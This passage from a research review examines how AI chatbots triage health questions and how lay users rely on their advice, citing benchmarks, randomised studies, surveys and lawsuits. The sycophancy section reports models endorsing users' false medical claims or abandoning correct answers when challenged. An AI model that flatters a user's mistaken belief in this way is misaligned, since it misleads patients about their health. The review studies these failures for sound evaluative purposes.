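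Their data also suggest that format does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. It had under-triaged the asthma patient with test results in 13 of 16 responses. Given the original prompt for that patient, the six other models recommended the emergency department in all 12 runs, so the version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy tested was probably worse at this case. However, the three original physicians judged that the asthma patient clearly needed emergency care, and the physician who audited the replies disagreed.

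The Mount Sinai test shows that the real product could give dangerous advice under exam conditions, but not how often it does so in ordinary conversations. Although the reply shows that the measured rate can triple depending on the wording and answer format, this does not establish that the product is safe.

### Psychiatric emergencies

AI models missed far fewer emergencies in a test of mental health cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 112 vignettes to 15 models, almost entirely in March and April. The models under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 responses to emergency vignettes (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The rate was 8.1% when the researchers counted only vignettes that at least three-quarters of clinicians had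 rated as emergencies.

The models mostly made the opposite mistake of overstating urgency, which accounted for 763 of their 786 wrong answers (97%). They did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, triaging only 19.6% correctly, whereas ChatGPT Health had done best on intermediate cases. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, which suggests developers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

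In this study, the models recognised 96.2% of emergencies when asked for a one-sentence recommendation, compared with 94.4% when they chose from a lettered scale. The effect of answer format evidently varies with the cases and the scoring.

The models' ratings of their own confidence did not help identify errors. The ratings were high in about 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

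These results probably overstate the models' accuracy. An AI wrote the patients' messages, which had a median length of 564 words and included every fact needed to judge the urgency, while a person in crisis might write one confused sentence. The researchers also tested the underlying models, not the consumer apps built on them. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant.

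### Results for newer models

Newer models still miss some serious cases. A November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, compared three models on 150 responses each, 50 of which concerned high-risk cases.

| Model | Under-triaged, all cases | Under-triaged, high-risk cases | Over-triaged, all cases |
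|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 7.3% |

The high-risk figures come from four, eight and 11 responses, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Over-triage was much rarer than in the psychiatric test, perhaps because the researchers accepted a second level of urgency as correct for some cases.

Cortico Health Technologies, a clinical software company, tests the most recent models in its *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*. In the October 2026 version, each model reads a doctor's intake summary for each of 900 synthetic patients and judges whether the patient needs prompt attention. A perfect model would score 100, and one that suspected a heart attack in every patient and sent them all for urgent care would score 0. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini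 3.1 Pro was small enough to be due to chance. The leading group missed fewer than 10% of patients with serious conditions and flagged roughly 20% to 40% of those with harmless conditions for prompt attention.

These scores depend on a disputable answer key. When Cortico Health Technologies reviewed an earlier version against the medical literature, it judged that about two-thirds of the answers that version had penalised were safe. Some of the models on the leaderboard also helped write the current scoring rules. The summaries were in a doctor's format, so the models did not have to work out what a worried person meant.

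These percentages don't measure how often health answers are wrong overall, because emergencies probably make up a far larger share of the tests than of everyday use. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who ask about a symptom have an emergency. An assistant that under-triages 5.5% of emergencies would miss an average of 0.55 of those 10, and one that under-triages 51.6% would miss about five. If half of the 1,000 could safely stay at home, over-triage at ChatGPT Health's rate would send 324 of them to a doctor, making it by far the more common error.

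### What the answers leave out

Triage is only one part of medical advice. A broader benchmark, by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, covers tests, drugs, follow-up and what to tell the patient. The researchers adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might consider. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9:

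- **7 to 9:** the doctor should do it, and leaving it out is an error of omission.
- **4 to 6:** the benefit is uncertain, so neither choice counts as harmful.
- **1 to 3:** the doctor should not do it, and recommending it is an error of commission.

The further the rating is from 5, the worse the potential harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. For example, a good answer about a simple urinary infection would include a urine test, a suitable antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Leaving out the antibiotic would be an error of omission, and suggesting an opioid for the pain would be an error of commission.

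In the revised 2026 version, with tests run mostly in May and June, 20 language models and four AI search tools for clinicians gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinicians' tools, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than following any of the models. But these were patients whose doctors had already decided they needed specialist advice. For many people who ask an assistant about a minor symptom, doing nothing is the right choice. A doctor might also have left out some of what the models left out. In a randomised study on the same cases, 101 generalist physicians scored higher with AI than with conventional resources, but lower than many of the models alone.

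Wu and colleagues warn that their rates are not estimates of real injuries. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. An omission would also cause harm only if someone treated the answer as complete. A lay person is more likely than a doctor to do that, because every sentence in an incomplete answer may be true and noticing what is missing requires medical knowledge.

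The benchmark also tested whether irrelevant details change the advice. The researchers made ten versions of each case, for instance by adding an old illness that should make no difference. Every model did worse on these versions, and real users will supply many such details.

### When the user is mistaken

Users also include mistaken beliefs in their questions, and models' answers sometimes agree with those beliefs. Researchers call this sycophancy. It is a particular problem for lay users because they may be asking to find out whether they are right.

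*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical questions in 1.2 million trials. When the first message contained a false claim, the models endorsed it 2.53% of the time. When the models first answered correctly and the simulated user then disputed the answer, they abandoned it 6.99% of the time. Clinicians make the same mistake with the roles reversed when they drop a correct diagnosis after wrong computer advice.

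Models gave in after a challenge 5.05% of the time when the user claimed to be a layperson and 9.01% when the user claimed to be a physician. Citing invented research made models more likely to accept a false claim in the first message, but less likely to give in after they had answered. Ping and colleagues found that the models examined the evidence more closely once they had given an answer. Even when models received the verified answer in advance, they still gave in after 6.30% of challenges, compared with 7.80% without it.

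Results varied widely between models, from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also rated all the answers, including its own, although its ratings closely matched those of human raters. All five were models that anyone can download, so the results may not hold for those behind the main consumer assistants.

In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,272 conversations with 14 models between March and September 2025. Each conversation used five scripted messages about a standard treatment, such as chemotherapy, or an unproven one, such as colloidal silver. Responses were unsafe in 14.4% of conversations when the user favoured an unproven treatment or doubted a standard one, and in 5.1% when the user's view matched the evidence.

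These figures overstate how often the models gave patients bad advice. The last message in each script asked for promotional content for a blog, and writing it accounted for 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure. A person deciding about their own treatment is unlikely to ask for that. Models actively endorsed something harmful in 43 conversations, or 3.4% of the total.

Longer conversations were safer in this study. For mistaken users, the unsafe rate was 8.1% when the five messages formed one conversation and 21.2% when the researchers sent each message separately. The study that found models give in more often after a challenge measured something different, so the two results may not conflict. Kouzy and colleagues point out that some messages made little sense on their own, such as one thanking the model for advice it had never given.

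The choice of model affected safety more than the user's framing did. The three safest models each had one unsafe conversation out of about 120, while the two worst, both downloadable, were unsafe in more than a third. Several of the 14 models have since been replaced, so these rates are weak evidence about the assistants people use in late 2026.

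## What do lay people do with AI health advice?

People often fail to get good health advice from an AI system that could give it. The best evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study at the University of Oxford. In the study, 1,298 UK adults each imagined being the patient in one or two everyday medical scenarios and decided what to do.

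Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The descriptions included irrelevant details about the patient's habits and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and their combined lists became the answer key.

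The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions they named counted as correct if they included at least one from the doctors' lists.

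| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant condition:** model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| **Relevant condition:** came up in the user's chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| **Relevant condition:** user named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Right level of care:** model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| **Right level of care:** user chose it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

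When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in about a third. The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that somewhat under half of the controls succeeded. The controls were also 1.57 times as likely to name one of the more serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

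The chatbots made no significant difference to the level of care people chose. Across all four groups, 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

The gap between the models and their users may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, which favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The chatbot groups also included people who wouldn't normally use a chatbot, and those who choose to ask one about their health may be better at it. Neither point explains why so many people left out a condition that had come up in their own chat.

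### Where the right answers were lost

Out of every 100 cases, the models alone found a relevant condition in about 95. When participants described the cases to the models, a relevant condition came up in about 69 chats, and fewer than 35 of the participants' final answers included one. So the models missed a relevant condition in roughly 26 more cases when participants described them, and in at least 34 others, participants left out a relevant condition that had come up in the chat.

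Much of the first loss came from people giving the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, some in response to the model's questions.

The models contributed to the loss too. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other chats, the model started with a right answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. Another model recommended an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation.

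The second loss occurred when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were right, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The GPs in Goddard's study had similar trouble telling good recommendations from bad ones, but their software gave one recommendation at a time and was right in 70% of cases.

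### Is this over-reliance?

Most of these failures are not over-reliance. When the model suggests the right condition and the user leaves it out, the user is under-relying on the model. A user who forgets to mention a symptom may well accept the poor answer that results, but the error began with the omission, and a warning to be sceptical would not supply the missing symptom.

Some users probably relied on the models too much. Two seemed to treat the model like a person when they explained their choices, and one of them wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". By contrast, one user appeared to withhold information on purpose and then use it to test the model's suggestions. Participants did not record an answer before they opened the chat, so the study cannot show how common over-reliance was or which participants gave up a right answer because of the model.

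Tests without human users can easily miss these problems. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Simulated patients and real people also did poorly on different scenarios. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. The error rates in the previous section are therefore a poor guide to what users believe after using these tools.

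### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues tested 600 German adults in March 2024. Unlike the Oxford researchers, they recorded participants' answers before showing them any advice. Each participant read a case written by a real patient who was deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. Participants saw a finished result instead of using a live chat, so they could not leave out a symptom.

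Of the 36 people who answered correctly and then saw wrong advice from ChatGPT, 14 (39%) changed their answer. That is close to the 35% of physicians in Chanda's study and lower than the 54% of physicians and students in Hedman's. With only 36 people, the true figure could plausibly be between about 25% and 55%. The tasks also differed, since choosing among three levels of care requires less medical knowledge than answering a dermatology question or diagnosing an ear infection.

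ChatGPT's advice did not make people more accurate overall. They chose the right level of care 54.8% of the time before seeing it and 54.2% afterwards, while the group that saw Ada's advice improved from 53.2% to 64.5%. Of the 299 people in the ChatGPT group, 249 kept their first choice, many of them because ChatGPT agreed with it. Of the 50 who changed, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 less urgent care. In cases where self-care was enough, the share who chose it fell from 16.3% to 8.1%.

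Interviews with 24 other people suggest one reason for this shift towards caution. When the advice contradicted what they had thought, or listed several alarming possibilities, some participants stopped trying to work out the answer and decided to see a doctor quickly. One, who had been fairly sure the problem was not urgent, said they changed their mind because ChatGPT had confused them by listing the worst diagnoses first. The advice changed these participants' decisions even though they had not exactly accepted it.

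How often people accepted correct advice is less clear because the published counts conflict. According to the paper, 38 of 52 people with a wrong first answer switched to ChatGPT's correct one. Adding the 14 who switched from right to wrong gives 52 changed answers, but only 50 people in the group changed their answer. These switches would also have raised accuracy by about eight points, but it stayed level. The 39% comes from the same counts, so it also needs confirmation.

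### Studies with newer models

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and much better models have appeared since. Better medical knowledge might not have helped participants much, because the models already named a relevant condition nearly every time they were given the full scenario. A newer model could help more by asking about missing symptoms and making its main conclusion hard to overlook.

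A Google study supports having AI agents ask more questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app and randomly assigned them to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of an AI agent. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible conditions, either by asking set questions or by continuing for a minimum number of turns.

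Breda and colleagues then checked whether the agent's top five conditions included the diagnosis participants said they had received from a health professional. The four versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate, on average, than the one that let the user lead. The comparison uses a small part of the sample, because only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis and clinicians reviewed 517 of those cases.

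This is good evidence that an assistant can recover some of the information users leave out. It does not address the second loss in the Oxford study, because the researchers scored the agent's list, not what people concluded from it. The agent was also built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is no longer a leading model.

In October 2026, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* reported on AI agents that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. People who used the agents were more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask than people who used a plain chatbot. They answered the survey right after the conversation, so the results do not show whether their appointments went better.

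### Ratings, intentions and behaviour

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) reached a more alarming conclusion than the Oxford study, using a different kind of evidence. They had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telemedicine website, and asked four physicians to judge its answers. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and were right about half the time, no better than chance.

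In the second, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them. The table gives their average ratings from the study's 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. All but the first row use a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
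| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People judged the low-accuracy answers valid 87% of the time and rated them about as highly as the doctors' answers. This is strong evidence that lay people have trouble spotting a poor medical answer when they see it on its own. The Oxford participants had the same trouble when they chose among a model's suggestions.

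The results are weaker evidence that people overtrust AI in particular. Participants did not know which answers came from an AI, so they were judging only the text. They also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and some of these were hurried and full of typing errors. In the third experiment, the answers were labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, but the labels had little effect. People did trust the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, which is consistent with the mild distrust of AI that Reis and colleagues found.

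The "low accuracy" group also included answers that were not clearly wrong. The physicians marked each answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and an answer with three "maybe accurate" ratings and one "accurate" rating went into this group. Some of the answers that participants trusted may therefore have been vague or incomplete rather than wrong.

Most importantly, the participants only imagined being the patient and rated how likely they would be to follow the advice, so they faced no consequences if they were mistaken. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of self-diagnosis and of following chatbot advice also relied largely on what people said they intended to do.

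People's trust in AI health advice only roughly predicts whether they change their minds. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, 385 UK adults chose a level of care for a written case, saw advice from OpenAI's o3 model, and chose again. For 146 of them, the advice differed from their first choice. Those who trusted the advice more were more likely to switch, but the correlation was only 0.35, so trust accounted for about 12% of the variation in switching. A general tendency to trust technology was almost unrelated to switching, with a correlation of 0.07. The experiment measured only on-screen choices about someone else's symptoms.

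### What users say they did

Surveys cover real health decisions, though they depend on people's memory and honesty. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of these, 48.4% said they had followed the advice and 19.4% said they had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

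These figures do not clearly show over-reliance. Chatbot users checked the advice less often, but they also acted on it less often, and people have little reason to check advice they are going to ignore. Measuring over-reliance would require knowing how many people followed advice without checking it. The sample is also small. Only 12 people made up the 19.4%, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 30%.

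In KFF's May 2026 poll, confidence among AI users was higher in those who use AI for health information at least monthly (69%) than in those who do so less often or never (51%). The poll provides limited evidence about whether people check AI health advice, because its questions about verifying information concerned social media, not AI.

In *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, 285 of 2,460 respondents (11.6%) said they had put off or cancelled care because of AI advice, and 465 (18.9%) said they had changed a healthcare decision. Only 1,525 respondents had ever used AI for health advice, so if all the delays came from that group, nearly one user in five had put off or cancelled care. A third of the sample were students and 29% worked in technology, so the figures may not apply to the general public. The figures also include people who rightly decided they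 did not need an appointment.

In KFF's earlier poll, 21% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health advice in the past year and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among older adults. Young people are healthier on average and more likely to lack insurance, so this gap doesn't measure how many went without care they needed.

Other users say AI brings them closer to their doctors. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China and surveyed 546 more. The interviewees said they used AI to judge how serious a symptom was, look after themselves before an appointment and prepare questions for it. Survey respondents who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also reported taking a more active part in their consultations. However, everyone surveyed had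 seen a health professional in the previous six months, so the survey excluded anyone whom AI had persuaded not to see one during that time. Those are the people most at risk from false reassurance.

### Reported injuries and lawsuits

A few people appear to have been seriously harmed after following AI health advice. The paper on the TAIGHA scale cites the case of a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromide poisoning after following advice on cutting down on salt. If that account is right, following the advice was a clear commission error.

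*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, a Newsweek article (Tanatarova, 2026), describes two lawsuits against OpenAI that make similar claims. In July 2026, a Florida man who had survived a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, alleged that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. In October, the family of a Seattle woman who had died from epilepsy after tapering off her medication sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the AI gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice.

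These are one side's allegations. To establish that the advice caused the harm, a court would need to know what each person asked, what ChatGPT answered, and what that person would have done without it. Some people stop taking epilepsy drugs or ignore the signs of a blood clot without consulting an AI.

Individual cases cannot show how often such harm occurs. Nobody knows how many people received similar advice and ignored it, how many were harmed without anyone linking the harm to the advice, or how many went to hospital in time because an assistant told them to. If ChatGPT's advice seriously harmed one in a million of the 300 million people who ask it about health each week, 300 people would be harmed every week, and few of those cases might reach a medical journal or a court. The few known cases are also consistent with a much lower rate.

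### How the predictions compare with the evidence

The studies of lay users give only indirect support to one of the six predictions from the clinical record, cast some doubt on another, and do not test the other four.

| Prediction | Result so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people accept wrong advice more often than clinicians do | Not supported | 39% gave up a right answer in Kopka's study, within the range for clinicians, but the tasks differed |
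| They miss dangers that the assistant does not raise | Some indirect support | Oxford participants with chatbots named fewer red-flag conditions than the controls |
| They stop reading repeated disclaimers | Untested | These studies did not follow people through repeated disclaimers |
| Frequent over-triage weakens their response to urgent advice | Untested | ChatGPT's advice made people more cautious, but each person saw it only once |
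| They check less as the assistant becomes more accurate | Untested | Yun and Bickmore measured checking at one time only |
| Other people catch fewer of the errors | Untested | Surveys count visits to doctors, not the mistakes that doctors corrected |

The evidence for the second prediction is indirect because Bean and colleagues did not separate the chats in which the model mentioned a red-flag condition from those in which it did not. Some participants may have missed a danger that the model had mentioned, which would be under-reliance rather than an omission error.

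The first prediction could still be right. Kopka's participants chose between three familiar options. Most people have some idea of when to see a doctor but know much less about whether two drugs are safe together.

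## Which interface designs help lay users rely on AI advice well?

Researchers have not yet shown that any interface design makes lay users better at telling good health advice from bad, though two narrower results are promising. In a nutrition task, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the interface made them think first. In a study in India, a short explanation seemed to make people more willing to accept sound advice. Disclaimers had mixed effects, and fuller warnings lowered trust without making people more certain about when to use AI.

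### Disclaimers and tone

A disclaimer should remind users that an answer may be wrong, so that they check it or see a doctor. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten answers were accurate and five were not. Seven of the 15 carried a disclaimer. Participants said whether they would follow each answer and whether they would seek a second opinion.

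Between 50% and 89% of participants would seek a second opinion on answers with a disclaimer, depending on the answer, compared with 41% to about 88% on answers without one. The 41% is doubtful because the paper's other figures for that answer leave more than a fifth of the responses unaccounted for.

The content of the answer probably mattered more than the disclaimer. The 89% figure was for an answer that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", which 77% of participants did not believe. The 50% figure was for an answer about a rash that 86% thought was accurate.

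The study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because accuracy, tone and the disclaimer's wording also changed between answers, and everyone saw the answers in the same order. A fairer test would show the same answer with and without the disclaimer. It would also have to run for months to show whether people stop reading the disclaimer.

Cautious wording could warn users too, but only if they notice it. Averaged across the answers, participants rated the chatbot's confidence at 4.9 out of 7 when the wording was meant to sound confident and 5.0 when it was meant to sound tentative, so the tentative wording was evidently easy to miss. One tentative answer said a headache with visual disturbance was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The researchers classed it as inaccurate, but 36% of participants thought it was accurate, a higher share than for any other inaccurate answer. The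 study therefore provides little evidence about how people would respond to uncertainty they did notice.

### Explaining the risks of AI

A more thorough warning can change people's attitudes, at least for a short time. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. In one group, 116 people saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below a chatbot conversation. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of AI, with an example from a health conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the AI's answer.

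The cards came in four versions, covering either general or health-specific risks, with or without extra cards on how language models work. All participants then viewed the same five health conversations.

Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 on a five-point scale among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who did not. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how the models work had no significant effect. People who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use AI than those who did not (3.85 versus 3.97).

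The cards shifted people's preference from AI towards web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but not significantly for companionship or lifestyle advice.

It is unclear whether the lower trust was an improvement, because participants never had to accept or reject an answer. People who have just read several examples of AI going wrong may also report less trust because they think the researchers expect it.

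The cards' effects seemed to depend on the person. They lowered trust most among people who knew little about AI, who had trusted it more to begin with. People who knew more became more confident about when to rely on it, while people who dislike effortful thinking became less confident. These results are tentative because Zhou and colleagues ran 15 such exploratory comparisons and measured knowledge of AI with only two questions. If the results hold up, the same warning could help well-informed users decide and leave others less sure.

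### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is meant to change how people reach a decision, not how they feel about AI. Clinicians have long used versions of it, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. The researchers tested three forcing designs:

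- **Answer first:** participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if participants clicked a button.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. It compares them with an interface that shows the suggestion and an explanation at once, and with no AI.

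| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups still did much worse than people who had no AI.

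Forcing also barely changed accuracy across all meals, which suggests that it made people reject some correct suggestions. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, so the table implies that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes forcing as reducing reliance on correct predictions.

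On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about five when the AI is right, so it would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about 21% of the time. This rough estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI. Still, it suggests using forcing only for decisions where a wrong answer is especially dangerous.

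Users may not welcome forcing designs. Participants rated them as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, though they did not trust them significantly less or want to use them significantly less often. But the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system least, so a company that chose designs by user ratings might drop the ones that protect people from wrong advice.

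Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. This was true for the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, but the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone. On the full task, when the AI was wrong, correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

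The evidence from health decisions is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In Kopka's study, lay people answered before seeing ChatGPT's advice, but 39% still gave up a right answer when the advice was wrong. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so answering first may have helped somewhat.

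### Advice that confirms a guess

A person who decides first may also feel too sure if the assistant agrees. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people, mostly under 35, read descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation that confirmed or contradicted their choice, and chose again.

Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the AI contradicted it and 1.2% of trials where the AI confirmed it. Confirmation raised their average confidence from 4.46 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale, while contradiction barely changed it (4.42 to 4.34). They took an average of 6.0 seconds to decide after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after a confirmation.

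The researchers interpret the uneven change in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, but this is only partly convincing. The average change after contradiction combines people who kept their diagnosis, whose confidence fell by 0.36 points, with people who switched and were now rating a different diagnosis. Those who kept their diagnosis may have had better reasons for it. It is also reasonable to feel more confident when a reliable second source agrees.

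The researchers did not designate any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment cannot show whether people's decisions got better or worse. But AI assistants sometimes endorse a user's mistaken belief, and these results suggest the user would then become more confident and decide faster.

The experiment also tested whether a machine-like voice would make people less easily swayed, perhaps by reminding them that they were not talking to a doctor. One voice had audible breaths and hesitations, and the other was flat and mechanical. Participants found the first warmer and more trustworthy, but which voice they heard made no detectable difference to their decisions. A large effect on confidence is unlikely, but the estimate for switching diagnoses is too imprecise to rule one out. Both voices sounded fairly artificial to participants, so a more lifelike one might have a different effect.

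### Questions before answers

An assistant that asks questions could draw out the symptoms that many people in the Oxford study left out. Sayres, Hao and colleagues developed one at Google through a series of small studies in which people asked about their own health (*Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025).

In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before it answered. The next version gave long answers with questions in the text, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI triage, warns of the same problem. If a dizzy user should answer a question next, putting that question at the end of a long reply makes it easy to miss.

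The Google team then put the questions in the main column and the answer in a separate panel. In the final study, 130 US adults used both this version and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The first reply contained a clarifying question in 88% of conversations with the new version and 8% with the standard one. Participants found the new version more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The two versions differed in behaviour and layout, so the study cannot show which difference mattered more.

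Sayres and colleagues measured people's opinions and told them not to act on the answers. Breda's Google study tested only the accuracy of the AI's list of possible conditions. In *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025), a model guided by 100 American Medical Association flowcharts followed them correctly 99.1% of the time. But those conversations were simulated, and simulated patients did far better than real people in the Oxford study. No published trial appears to have tested whether clarifying questions lead lay users to better decisions.

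According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for relevant context and recognising urgent situations.

Another option is to teach people how to use the assistant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomly assigned people in 11 Chinese provinces to use a health chatbot with or without first taking short tutorials on skills such as starting a conversation. Among the 2,113 people analysed, those who had the tutorials scored higher for awareness of their health needs, as judged from their conversations (2.95 compared with 2.34). The gain was twice as large among people aged 40 and over as among younger people, but smaller in rural areas than in cities. The trial did not measure what care people then sought.

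### Keeping urgent messages distinct

Hospitals use severity tiers to make alerts about the most serious risks stand out. An AI assistant could similarly show "call an ambulance" in its own colour and position, apart from the routine suggestion to consult a doctor. This might stop people from mistaking an urgent message for another disclaimer and skipping it, but nobody appears to have tested it with lay users.

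The nearest evidence suggests that a clear label is not enough to help lay users rely on AI advice well. Symptomate, a public symptom-checking website, uses a questionnaire or a chat with a language model to assign each user one of five levels of care. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) analysed 116,890 completed sessions, after which users could say what they intended to do.

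| Advice | Intended to follow it, chat | Intended to follow it, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Care for yourself at home | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Go to the emergency room | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Call an ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

Most people who got emergency advice did not plan to follow it. As with clinicians' overrides, some of these decisions may have been right, because some of the advice may have been too cautious and no clinician reviewed the cases. Some users may have been testing the site with invented symptoms.

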